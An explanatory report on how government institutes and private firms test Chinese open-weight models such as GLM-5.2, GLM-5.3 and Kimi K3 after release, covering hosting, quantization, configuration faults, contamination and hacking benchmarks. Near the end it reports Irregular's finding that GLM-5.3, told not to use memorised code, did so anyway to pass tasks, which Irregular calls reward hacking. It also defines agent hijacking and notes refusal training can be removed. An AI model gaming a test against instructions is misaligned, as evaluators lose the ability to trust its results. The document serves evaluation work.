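# Evaluating foreign AI models after release, without the developer's cooperation

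## Who tests foreign models after release, and what they have to work with

Governments test AI models to learn what the models can do and how easily people could misuse them. These are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, write software and, when connected to tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. Testers often work with the company that built the model. Sometimes, though, a government institute tests a model that is already in public use and whose developer, usually in another country, has given the institute no early access and little information about the model's training or safeguards. Since 2025, most published examples of such testing have involved Chinese models, from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (Zhipu AI in China). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security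 Institute (AISI) did most of this testing.

A cooperating developer can give testers a copy before release, a version with the usual restrictions switched off, internal documents, and access to staff who answer questions. Without cooperation, testers have only what the public has. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a report on Moonshot's Kimi K3 published a week after the model's release, includes tests under both conditions. For comparison, the two institutes ran closed American models with their protective filters disabled, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public cannot get those versions, and presumably only the developers could have supplied them. The institutes describe no such arrangement with Moonshot. They say the way K3 was hosted limited them to some of their tests of hacking ability.

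If a filter blocks a request for attack code, the model fails the task and gets a lower score, even if it could have written the code.

A developer that learns of a weakness before release can fix it or hold the model back. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once a model is published for download, its developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, because anyone can keep, alter and pass on a copy. Findings after that point are mostly useful to others, such as businesses choosing a model and defenders of computer networks. AISI describes the time that open models take to catch up with the best closed ones as time for those defenders to prepare.

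### Weights, post-training and safeguards

A language model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, has 320 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run, alter and inspect the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. People often call these models "open source", but Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, considers the term imprecise because the developers usually keep the training data and code private. A tester who downloads the weights therefore has the finished model but very little information about how it was made.

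Other developers keep the weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model on the developer's computers and receive its reply. The developer can replace the model without notice and can put hidden filters between it and the customer. Downloaded weights do not change, so a tester can run one fixed version of the model, called a snapshot, on owned or rented servers. Engineers call this self-hosting.

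A model may be available only as a service for a short while before its weights are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it delayed the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Z.ai used the delay for a safety evaluation with security partners it had vetted. GLM-5.3 therefore had some outside testing before anyone could download it, by testers the developer chose.

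Developers first train a base model on large text collections, then post-train it to shape its skills, its manner and which requests it refuses. Z.ai states on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training. The company adds that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected as it scaled up post-training. A tester could not have carried results for GLM-5.2 over to GLM-5.3, even though the two share a base.

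Post-training also produces the model-level safeguards, which are the refusals and other restraints built into the weights. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account controls that a host adds around a model, so two companies offering the same open-weight model may use different filters, or none. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the model-level safeguards. AISI notes that a user with the weights can often undo refusal training easily, and CAISI (2026), in its assessment of GLM-5.2, cautions that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts. To interpret a claim that a model "has weak safeguards", a reader needs to know which level the tester examined and on whose servers.

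Some developers release a model with a system card, a report on its tests, risks and safeguards. An outside tester could learn from it what the developer meant the model to refuse. When there is no system card, testers use other public documents. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used the benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test tasks) in DeepSeek's technical report and ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends.

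### The institutes and their instructions

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. In America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to research frontier models (the most capable ones) from the People's Republic of China and to publish evaluations of them. NIST's announcement of the first such evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also lists CAISI's wider duties, which are to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and the security vulnerabilities and foreign influence that might come with using an adversary's AI.

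This list explains some of the choices in the DeepSeek evaluation. Besides testing programming and mathematics, CAISI counted downloads and measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Download counts would be of little use to an engineer who wanted to know only whether a model was safe to install.

The same announcement describes CAISI as American industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. CAISI therefore works with American developers and also grades their foreign competitors, and the politicians above it have been open about the result they favour. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to look for precautions against selective reporting, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. CAISI took one such precaution with DeepSeek V4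 Pro by committing to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results.

AISI, the British institute, has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. Its post on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro was its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, but the post also mentions internal evaluations of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In Britain, at least, evaluators have therefore done more testing than they have published.

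Japan's government has published technical tests too. Its AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, reported on GLM-5.2 on 2 October 2026 and on GLM-5.3 on 30 October, according to the Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Both reports cover exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The institute tested GLM-5.3 after others had reported that it was better at this than GLM-5.2. It proposes that companies use such results, among other information, to decide which flaws to fix first.

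Private testers can do similar work, since they can download the same weights. Anthropic, an American developer that competes with Z.ai, examined GLM-5.3's hacking ability and safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The security research firm Irregular tested the model's ability to carry out simulated attacks on computer networks, as The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

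### The public evaluations to date

The table below lists the government evaluations in order of publication. "Release" means the day the developer announced or launched the model, which for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 was before the weights became public. The report date is the date of first publication; NIST has since revised several of its pages, including the one on Kimi K3, which it updated on 12 August 2026. "Weights public" means only that anyone could download the model by the time of the report. The table also shows how the institute ran the model, where this is known. For example, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reported that CAISI ran the weights of the first three DeepSeek models locally rather than through the company's API.

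AISI's post is undated, but it describes the publication of Kimi K3's weights at the end of July as upcoming, so it dates from July or shortly before. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on NIST's website on 17 September 2026.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and a model acting on a user's behalf follows them instead of doing the user's task.

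| Model and tester | Release | Report | Days between | Form of access | Subjects tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (NIST) | January, May and August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 250, 125 and 40 | Weights, run locally | Capability in several fields, cost, jailbreaks, agent hijacking, party narratives, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI) | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Weights public | Cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics, censorship, adoption |
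| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most | Weights, run on cloud servers | Cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics, cost |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Weights public | Overall capability, cyber, refusals in cyber and biology, jailbreaks, agent hijacking |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (UK AISI) | June and April 2026 | About July 2026 | About one month and three months | Weights public; not run through the developers' own services | Cyber, cost |
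| Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI) | 16 July 2026; weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Hosted model; route not described | Cyber |
| GLM-5.3 (CAISI) | 14 August 2026; weights about two weeks later | 17 September 2026 | 34; about 20 from the weights | Weights public | Cyber |
| GLM-5.2 (Japan's institute) | 16 June 2026 | 2 October 2026 | 108 | Weights public | Exploit development |
| GLM-5.3 (Japan's institute) | 14 August 2026; weights about two weeks later | 30 October 2026 | 77; about 63 from the weights | Weights public | Exploit development |

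Since the first DeepSeek report, CAISI has usually published about a month after a model's release. Part of that month is spent on publishing. CAISI completed its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and announced the results nine days later. A month is quick for a government report but long given how quickly companies release new models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 28 days after CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, and Japan's institute reported on GLM-5.2 seven weeks after that announcement.

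The reports have also narrowed in scope. The early ones cover most of what the Action Plan asked for, but those on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 cover only hacking. The institutes attribute K3's narrower testing to its hosting. The testing of GLM-5.3 was probably limited to hacking because Z.ai itself had warned of the model's ability in that area, which made it the urgent question. The reports don't show how GLM-5.3 handles dangerous questions about biology, and the omission is not evidence that it handles them safely.

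### What each kind of access is worth

Because their access to Kimi K3 was limited, the institutes had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They had more tasks, from more areas of hacking, for every other model in the comparison, so the estimate for K3 has a wider margin of error. AISI had already said that it would run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were public.

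A tester who has the weights can repeat a test months later on exactly the same model. The tester can also keep the test questions private. Some of the most useful questions are secret, and sending them through a developer's API reveals them to the developer, who could train the next model on them. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers, so its unpublished tasks did not have to pass through DeepSeek's. But the tester needs expensive hardware and must set the model up correctly, because a setup mistake can make a good model look poor.

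An API has one advantage over the weights because it lets testers see the product as customers use it, including its filters. This makes it more useful for finding out what happens when an employee uses the developer's own service.

Developers, including those of open-weight models, can also help testers who have either kind of access. Their help can settle questions that outside testing can't, such as what the training data contained. But the developer decides what to show and when, and may still change the model between the test and the release.

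| Access | What the tester gains | What the tester lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A snapshot that nobody can change or withdraw; no hidden filters; private test questions; the ability to alter and inspect the model | Training data and usually code; the developer's account of the intended safeguards; a view of the filters on the developer's own service |
| API only | The service as customers meet it; no need for special hardware | Certainty about which version is answering; a way to switch filters off; secrecy for the test questions; the ability to alter or inspect the model |
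| The developer's help | Time before release; versions with system-level safeguards off; internal documents and staff who can explain them | Control over what the developer shows and when; in most cases, the weights of a closed model |

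## Choosing a version and running it correctly

A model's name often covers many different downloads. Alibaba's Qwen3 family contains 32 models, according to *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The smallest can run on a phone, the largest has 235 billion weights, and each comes at several levels of compression. Some models also have a "thinking" variant that reasons at length before it answers. If a report names only the family, readers can't tell which version the tester ran.

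The institutes have mostly tested a developer's newest and strongest model. That makes sense for judging how dangerous the best available system is, but many people keep using older versions. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed requests sent in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a Chinese service that passes customers' requests to different hosts. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together drew 32% of the demand for the models charted, more than the newer V3.2. Li, He and colleagues work for the company behind AI Ping and caution that their sample doesn't show worldwide market shares. Better figures are hard to get. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models but that much of this use is hard to track.

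The tester should also record the exact revision of the files. Weights come with configuration files, including a chat template, which converts a conversation into the text format the model was trained on. Moonshot corrected the template for its Kimi K2 models after their release, so two testers with identical weights could have got different results depending on when they downloaded the files.

Corrections like this are a reason not to start testing on the day of release. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that hosting companies ran the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. New models tend to arrive with bugs that engineers fix over the following weeks. A tester who waits gets a result less affected by these bugs, but more people will have adopted the model by then.

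### Whose servers to use

The developer's API takes the least work to set up and shows what a paying customer gets. However, CNAS points out that requests to a service hosted in China pass through Chinese infrastructure, and that customers have no technical way to check which model wrote the reply or whether anyone altered it. A downloaded model lacks the service's system-level safeguards. OpenAI, for example, warns users of gpt-oss, its open-weight models, that they may have to add their own safeguards to match those in its API.

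An API can also make a model look more capable than the downloaded copy. Moonshot's service tidies up parts of the conversation before Kimi K2 receives it and stops the model from using tools that the customer hasn't offered. The format of the requests can also affect results. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on one test of agents differed by 23 percentage points between its own API format and the industry's standard one.

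Third-party hosts are companies that run open-weight models on their own computers and sell access. A British or American tester can choose a domestic host, which keeps test questions away from the developer and requires no special hardware. But the host still sees the questions, and it may have changed the model. *TOPLOC* (2025), a paper on verifying such services, lists the usual changes: storing numbers less precisely, compressing the model's working memory, trimming the weights, and rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before the user's text). *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) argues that the expense of running large models gives hosts an incentive to substitute smaller or compressed ones. *compar:IA* (2026), from the team behind the French government's model-comparison site, warns that some hosts may do so without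 telling customers.

Self-hosting avoids these problems but makes the tester responsible for the hardware and every setting. Moonshot's procedure for checking that a host runs a Kimi model properly, which comes before any evaluation, takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight specialised chips each.

### How CAISI ran GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a self-hosted test in unusual detail. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent nothing to Z.ai's API or to other companies that host the model. CAISI cautions that tests through those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

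CAISI then had to choose between two versions of the weights, FP16 and FP8. FP16 stores each weight in 16 bits, enough for 65,536 values, while FP8 uses 8 bits and allows at most 256. Converting weights to a less precise format is called quantization. Software rounds each weight to the nearest value in the smaller format, usually after rescaling groups of weights to fit its range. Going from FP16 to FP8 halves the memory the weights need. GLM-5.1, an earlier model in the series with 744 billion weights, would need about 1,490 gigabytes in FP16 and 744 in FP8. The rounding errors are small and partly cancel out, but a model bases each word on the words before it, so an early error can affect the rest of a long answer.

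CAISI tested the FP8 version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. CAISI inferred this from a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model services. Testing FP8 comes close to measuring what most users get. It is less suited to measuring the most the model can do, since anyone with enough hardware can run the FP16 version. Running both versions on the same tasks would show whether the difference matters.

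CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for the remaining settings. These included the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and top-p, which excludes unlikely words. They also included the system prompt, how much text the model could read and write, and whether its earlier reasoning stayed available to it during a long task. CAISI set the amount of reasoning to the maximum.

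Mistakes in these settings are common. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that users often complained of odd test scores from the company's K2 Thinking model, and that wrong temperature or top-p settings caused a significant portion of these cases. Moonshot responded by locking both settings in its API, but they are not locked on a self-hosted copy.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Z.ai supplies a short prompt for mathematics problems that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics results were 5 to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% with the prompt on SMT 2025, a set of 58 competition problems, which placed it second among the five models in CAISI's table. A 5% drop would have put it last. Using the developer's prompt gives the model a fair chance, but Epoch AI warns that customising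 the set-up for each model makes the models harder to compare and risks tuning them to the test.

### How much the same model varies between hosts

Epoch AI ran five open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, changing only the host and averaging four runs. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts rejected requests when they were busy, some returned empty or unfinished answers, and some had lower length limits than they advertised. Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if the host still returned an error after several attempts, which is stricter than its normal practice. Part of the variation therefore reflects unreliable service.

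The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more heavily, with 16 runs per host on GPQA-Diamond and 32 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that scores varied most on AIME. Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, reports that Amazon's service scored 6.3 percentage points below the leading host on GPQA-Diamond and 10% below it on AIME. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were only 4.1 points apart on GPQA-Diamond, so a poor choice of host could hide a real difference between two models or create a false one. Durner adds that later scores were higher, so a temporary fault probably caused at least some of the gap.

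Other researchers have tried to determine whether a host is running the advertised model at all. *DiFR* (2025) compared public services for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with a reference copy that the researchers ran themselves. Groq's service came close to the reference, while those of Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. *DiFR* stresses that divergence means a different configuration and doesn't show that the answers were worse.

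*KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, flagged 12 of 42 services on eleven reseller platforms as inconsistent with the model they advertised. Ten claimed to offer expensive closed models from Anthropic. The other two claimed to offer GLM-4.7, which five platforms sold. Every service advertising DeepSeek-V3.2 passed. On this evidence, outright substitution is a smaller problem for open-weight models than faulty or altered set-ups.

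Tests for detecting quantization don't offer an easy way to make third-party hosts safe for evaluation. Epoch AI notes that they need a correctly configured local copy of the model to compare against, and a tester who has one could run the evaluation on it instead.

### Checking the set-up against the developer's scores

Self-hosting can introduce the same faults, so CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026. It says it reproduced the scores, and it treats this as ruling out configuration errors and showing that FP8 did no significant harm. Lower scores could have resulted from either CAISI's set-up or an exaggerated claim by Z.ai. Finding out which can take a long time. Epoch AI says that searching for a set-up that matches known scores is laborious and is one of the main reasons evaluations of open models are slow.

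A match is good evidence against large errors but weaker evidence against small ones, because the tests are short. CAISI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond with a standard error of 2 points, so a fault that lowered the score by two or three points could go unnoticed. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on the same test and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread it could not distinguish from chance variation. CAISI doesn't report its AIME 2026 score or how close a match it required.

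AIME still makes the check stronger because its problems require long answers. Moonshot AI uses the 2025 edition to catch quantization damage and memory faults that tests with shorter answers miss. CAISI reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond score for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Neither test involves tools, so neither shows whether a model works properly as an agent. An agent acts by writing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format to do things such as run a command or search a file. The serving software has to recognise each instruction and carry it out. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. On the 4,000 requests in Moonshot's test of tool use, his copy produced 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's own API had produced 1,286.

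He found three causes. vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. The chat template garbled conversations in which an earlier message was empty. vLLM also discarded tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected form, and the model tended to write such labels when similar ones appeared earlier in the conversation. The missing marker would have damaged ordinary answers too, so a question-and-answer test might have revealed it. The other two faults appear only when the model uses tools.

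After Moonshot's engineers helped correct the template, the copy made 1,325 tool calls, of which about 1,000 were valid. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API has a component that prevents such calls. vLLM had no equivalent, so even a correctly configured copy behaved differently from the official service.

| Fault | What happens | Would matching scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME rule it out? |
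|---|---|---|
| Length limit too low | Answers break off | Yes, if it affects many questions |
| Wrong temperature or top-p | Answers become less reliable | Only if the loss is larger than chance variation |
| Damage from quantization | Errors build up in long answers | Partly; AIME is the better test |
| Template garbles earlier tool calls | The agent loses track of its task | No |
| Software discards valid tool calls | The agent's actions have no effect | No |
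| Developer's extra controls missing | The agent calls tools it doesn't have | No |

Such faults can distort security results as well as capability scores. An agent that can't send email can't obey a hidden instruction to send one, so broken tool calls would make a model look resistant to hijacking. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 solved 75.3% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, which requires an agent to repair real software. This is indirect evidence that its tool calls worked. A milder fault would be harder to detect, because scores on agent tasks depend so much on the scaffold, the software around the model. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score on the same benchmark by up to 15%. CAISI acknowledges that its own scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

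GLM-5.2 also has two official scores on ExploitBench, which tests how well models write attack code. It scored 21.4% in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the UK AISI / CAISI report on Kimi K3. Neither document explains the difference.

A separate test of tool use would fill much of this gap. The tester could send the same harmless, public requests to the self-hosted copy and to the developer's API, then compare the tool calls each returns. The private questions would stay on the tester's servers.

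### The proposal for assessments within 72 hours

These checks take time, and CNAS thinks the US government is already too slow. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) calls on the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, including new model families and significant upgrades, such as the step from DeepSeek R1 to R1-0528. Commerce would announce in advance which developers and systems it planned to test. The assessments would include at least the tests of agent hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship that CAISI used in 2025. Classified findings would go to US agencies, and to allies where appropriate, within 96 hours. CNAS believes CAISI could do this if its leadership told it to, and asks Congress for at least $10–20 million a year to fund the work.

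None of the published government assessments appears to have met that deadline. The Kimi K3 assessment took seven days. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 after 22 days and published it after 31, and its report on GLM-5.3 took 34. CNAS complains that Commerce had published only three assessments by June 2026, each weeks or months after the technical work ended. That delay seems overstated for the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, which CAISI carried out in April, the month the model was released, and published on 1 May. The pace has since increased, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models by mid-August.

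The case for evaluating a model quickly is that people start using it immediately, and CNAS argues that even a preliminary warning is better than none. Comparisons with other models also go out of date quickly. For example, Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September in Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

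A model is hardest to run correctly in its first three days. Moonshot's 15-hour check would take up a fifth of that time even if it found nothing wrong, and fixing a fault like the one in Kimi K2's template may require the developer's help. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the three-day deadline would have passed before the weights were available to download. Testers would have had to send their questions to a service they didn't control, with the risks that CNAS itself describes.

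A rushed test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is a poor basis for calling the model weak or secure. If a model writes a working exploit on the second day, it has that ability, whatever is wrong with the set-up. If it fails, or resists every attempt to hijack it, the tester has to rule out a configuration fault before drawing any conclusion. A broken set-up could therefore produce false reassurance in a 72-hour report, for example on the hijacking test in CNAS's minimum list.

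## Measuring capability when the training data are unknown

A model that runs correctly can still get a misleading score. The score will be too high if the training data included the test questions or their answers, a problem researchers call contamination, and too low if the tester gives the model unsuitable tools or too little time. Both problems are harder to detect without the developer's help, and one can hide the other by offsetting its effect on the score.

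### Why testers can't rule out contamination

Once a benchmark is public, people post solutions, discuss the questions and copy them into other collections. Developers gather much of this text for training. A developer can search its training data for a test's questions and remove them, or at least report how many it found. An outside tester can't do this, even after downloading the whole model, because the weights contain no readable copy of the training text.

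Post-training adds to the uncertainty. Developers often train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as repairing software or solving mathematics problems, and many benchmarks consist of similar tasks. A developer can train a model on close imitations of a benchmark without using the benchmark's own questions. The model's score would then be a poor guide to its performance on other kinds of work, even though a search of the training data for the exact questions would find nothing.

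SWE-Bench Verified, one of the tests CAISI gave GLM-5.2, is very exposed to contamination. Its 489 problems come from 12 popular open-source projects whose public records contain the programmers' fixes. Any model trained on public code may have seen some of them. This applies to American models too, since their developers also keep their training data private. Contamination therefore doesn't necessarily favour the foreign model in a comparison, but testers don't know how much it has raised either score.

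Memorization affects the ranking more when models answer nearly every question on a test correctly. CAISI's three mathematics tests draw on student competitions, and all five models in its table scored at least 95% on each. SMT 2025 has 58 problems, so one memorized answer is worth 1.7 percentage points, and only 3.7 points separate the best model from the worst.

### Held-out tests

The usual remedy is a held-out benchmark, a set of questions that the tester keeps private. CAISI wrote one called PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. CAISI then runs hidden checks on the new version and reports the highest percentage that it passed. The table compares these scores with those on the public SWE-Bench Verified.

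| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated benchmark of its own, evidently PortBench. The public scores alone made GLM-5.2 look much closer to the leading American models. It was 5.7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 36.3 points behind on PortBench.

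The last column is not a reliable measure of contamination. PortBench seems to be harder and tests a different skill, so a model may do worse on it for reasons unrelated to memory. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six points on the public test but trailed it by 17 on the private one, and its drop was almost as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. To isolate contamination, a tester would need public and private questions of the same type and difficulty.

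Private questions also become less private with use. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud-based APIs. The PortBench tasks have therefore probably passed through outside companies' computers, but only in tests of American models. There is no sign that anyone has trained on the tasks, but doing so would give later American models an unfair advantage in CAISI's published comparisons.

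The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, has the same weakness. Its organisers don't publish these puzzles, but they use them to test commercial models through APIs, so several companies' servers have received them.

Because PortBench's tasks are secret, nobody outside CAISI can check whether they are fair or whether the hidden checks are correct. Secret tasks may also be based on public material. If the programs in PortBench are well known, a model could have learned from versions in other programming languages that may already be online.

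### Recent tasks and ExploitBench

Another remedy is to test the model on material published after it finished training. The developer may not say when the training data end, but nothing published after a tester downloads the weights can have influenced that copy. The same isn't true of a model behind an API, because the developer can update it. The next model may have trained on the tasks used to test this one, so testers need to keep finding new tasks, and for a fair comparison they have to run the older models on each new set.

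Using only recent test problems can do little to ensure that a model hasn't seen them in training. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws found after 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. People could have published analyses of many of these flaws by the time GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, although CAISI calls the flaws recent.

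For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to write the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark's software runs the exploit and records which of 16 capabilities it achieved. These range in severity from reaching the flawed code or crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The score is the percentage of these capabilities that the model achieved, so a model can score well without completing an attack.

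A model's score depends heavily on what is counted. CAISI gives Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) instead reports Anthropic's count of complete exploits, in which the same model succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, or 14%, and GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50. CAISI's percentage for one model therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's for another.

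Japan's AI Safety Institute also used ExploitBench and, as 日本時事新聞 reports, warned that the results can't show whether a model worked out an attack or drew on something it had learned. A working exploit for a known flaw is dangerous to anyone who hasn't installed the patch, even if the model remembered most of it. But a remembered exploit is very little evidence that the model could find unknown flaws, an ability the institute says its test didn't measure.

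Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. Kumari writes that in one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a working attack. A model can't recall a flaw that nobody has described, so this is better evidence of original ability than any ExploitBench score. But human researchers took part, and one successful session doesn't give testers a success rate to compare with another model's.

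### What Irregular found in GLM-5.3's transcripts

A tester can also see how a model reached its answers by reading the transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what it wrote and did. The security firm Irregular did this in its October 2026 study of GLM-5.3, using the weights Z.ai had released. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* describes three sets of tests.

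In one set of tests, GLM-5.3 attempted 13 simulated attacks on computer networks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that the firm designed these scenarios because tests of isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of a real attack, in which each stage depends on earlier ones. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds once in many attempts gets the same credit as one that always succeeds.

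Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed one scenario in August, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of its ten scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12 of its scenarios, but the tests differed, so these results support only a rough ranking.

In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws deliberately planted in open-source code. Irregular reviewed the transcripts of successful runs with the help of an AI agent. In roughly 80% of the runs examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to its success. A model that can recall the original code can compare it with the altered version, which is much easier than analysing unfamiliar code.

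GLM-5.3 would not necessarily have failed 80% of the time without its memory. Help Net Security notes that in some runs the remembered code gave an early clue, while in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. The figure also covers only successful runs. To find out how much memory raised the success rate, Irregular would need to repeat the test with flaws of similar difficulty planted in private code.

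The flaws were planted in familiar code, so new questions weren't enough to prevent contamination. Irregular points out that cutting off internet access doesn't help either, because the model has already memorised the code. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem also affects tests of American models and isn't evidence that Z.ai trained its model to cheat.

Using remembered code broke no rules in that test. In another, Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 from outputting code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used that code to get correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means earning a good score while evading the purpose of the task. A tester who checked only the answers would have marked these runs as successes. Telling the model not to use its memory therefore does not reliably remove contamination.

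Transcripts have limits too. A model may use memorized material without writing it down, and an AI agent helping to review the transcripts can misjudge them. Finding no visible recall is therefore much weaker evidence than a finding like Irregular's. The tester also needs complete transcripts, which the software around a model doesn't always save.

### Getting a model to do its best

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, time or further training to get the best performance from a model. It matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, because an attacker can keep trying different methods long after the tester has stopped.

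Much of the work goes into the agent scaffold. CAISI used ReAct, a simple scaffold included in Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. In ReAct, the model writes down its reasoning before each action and sees the result before choosing the next. For ExploitBench, CAISI adapted ReAct to match the benchmark's official scaffold.

Developers often use more elaborate test setups. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, describes a test that ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at the highest effort setting and with room for a million tokens (words or parts of words). Z.ai also had a language model look for cheating in place of some of the benchmark's automatic checks, because those checks could reject valid solutions. A tester who kept the original checks could get a different score from the same weights.

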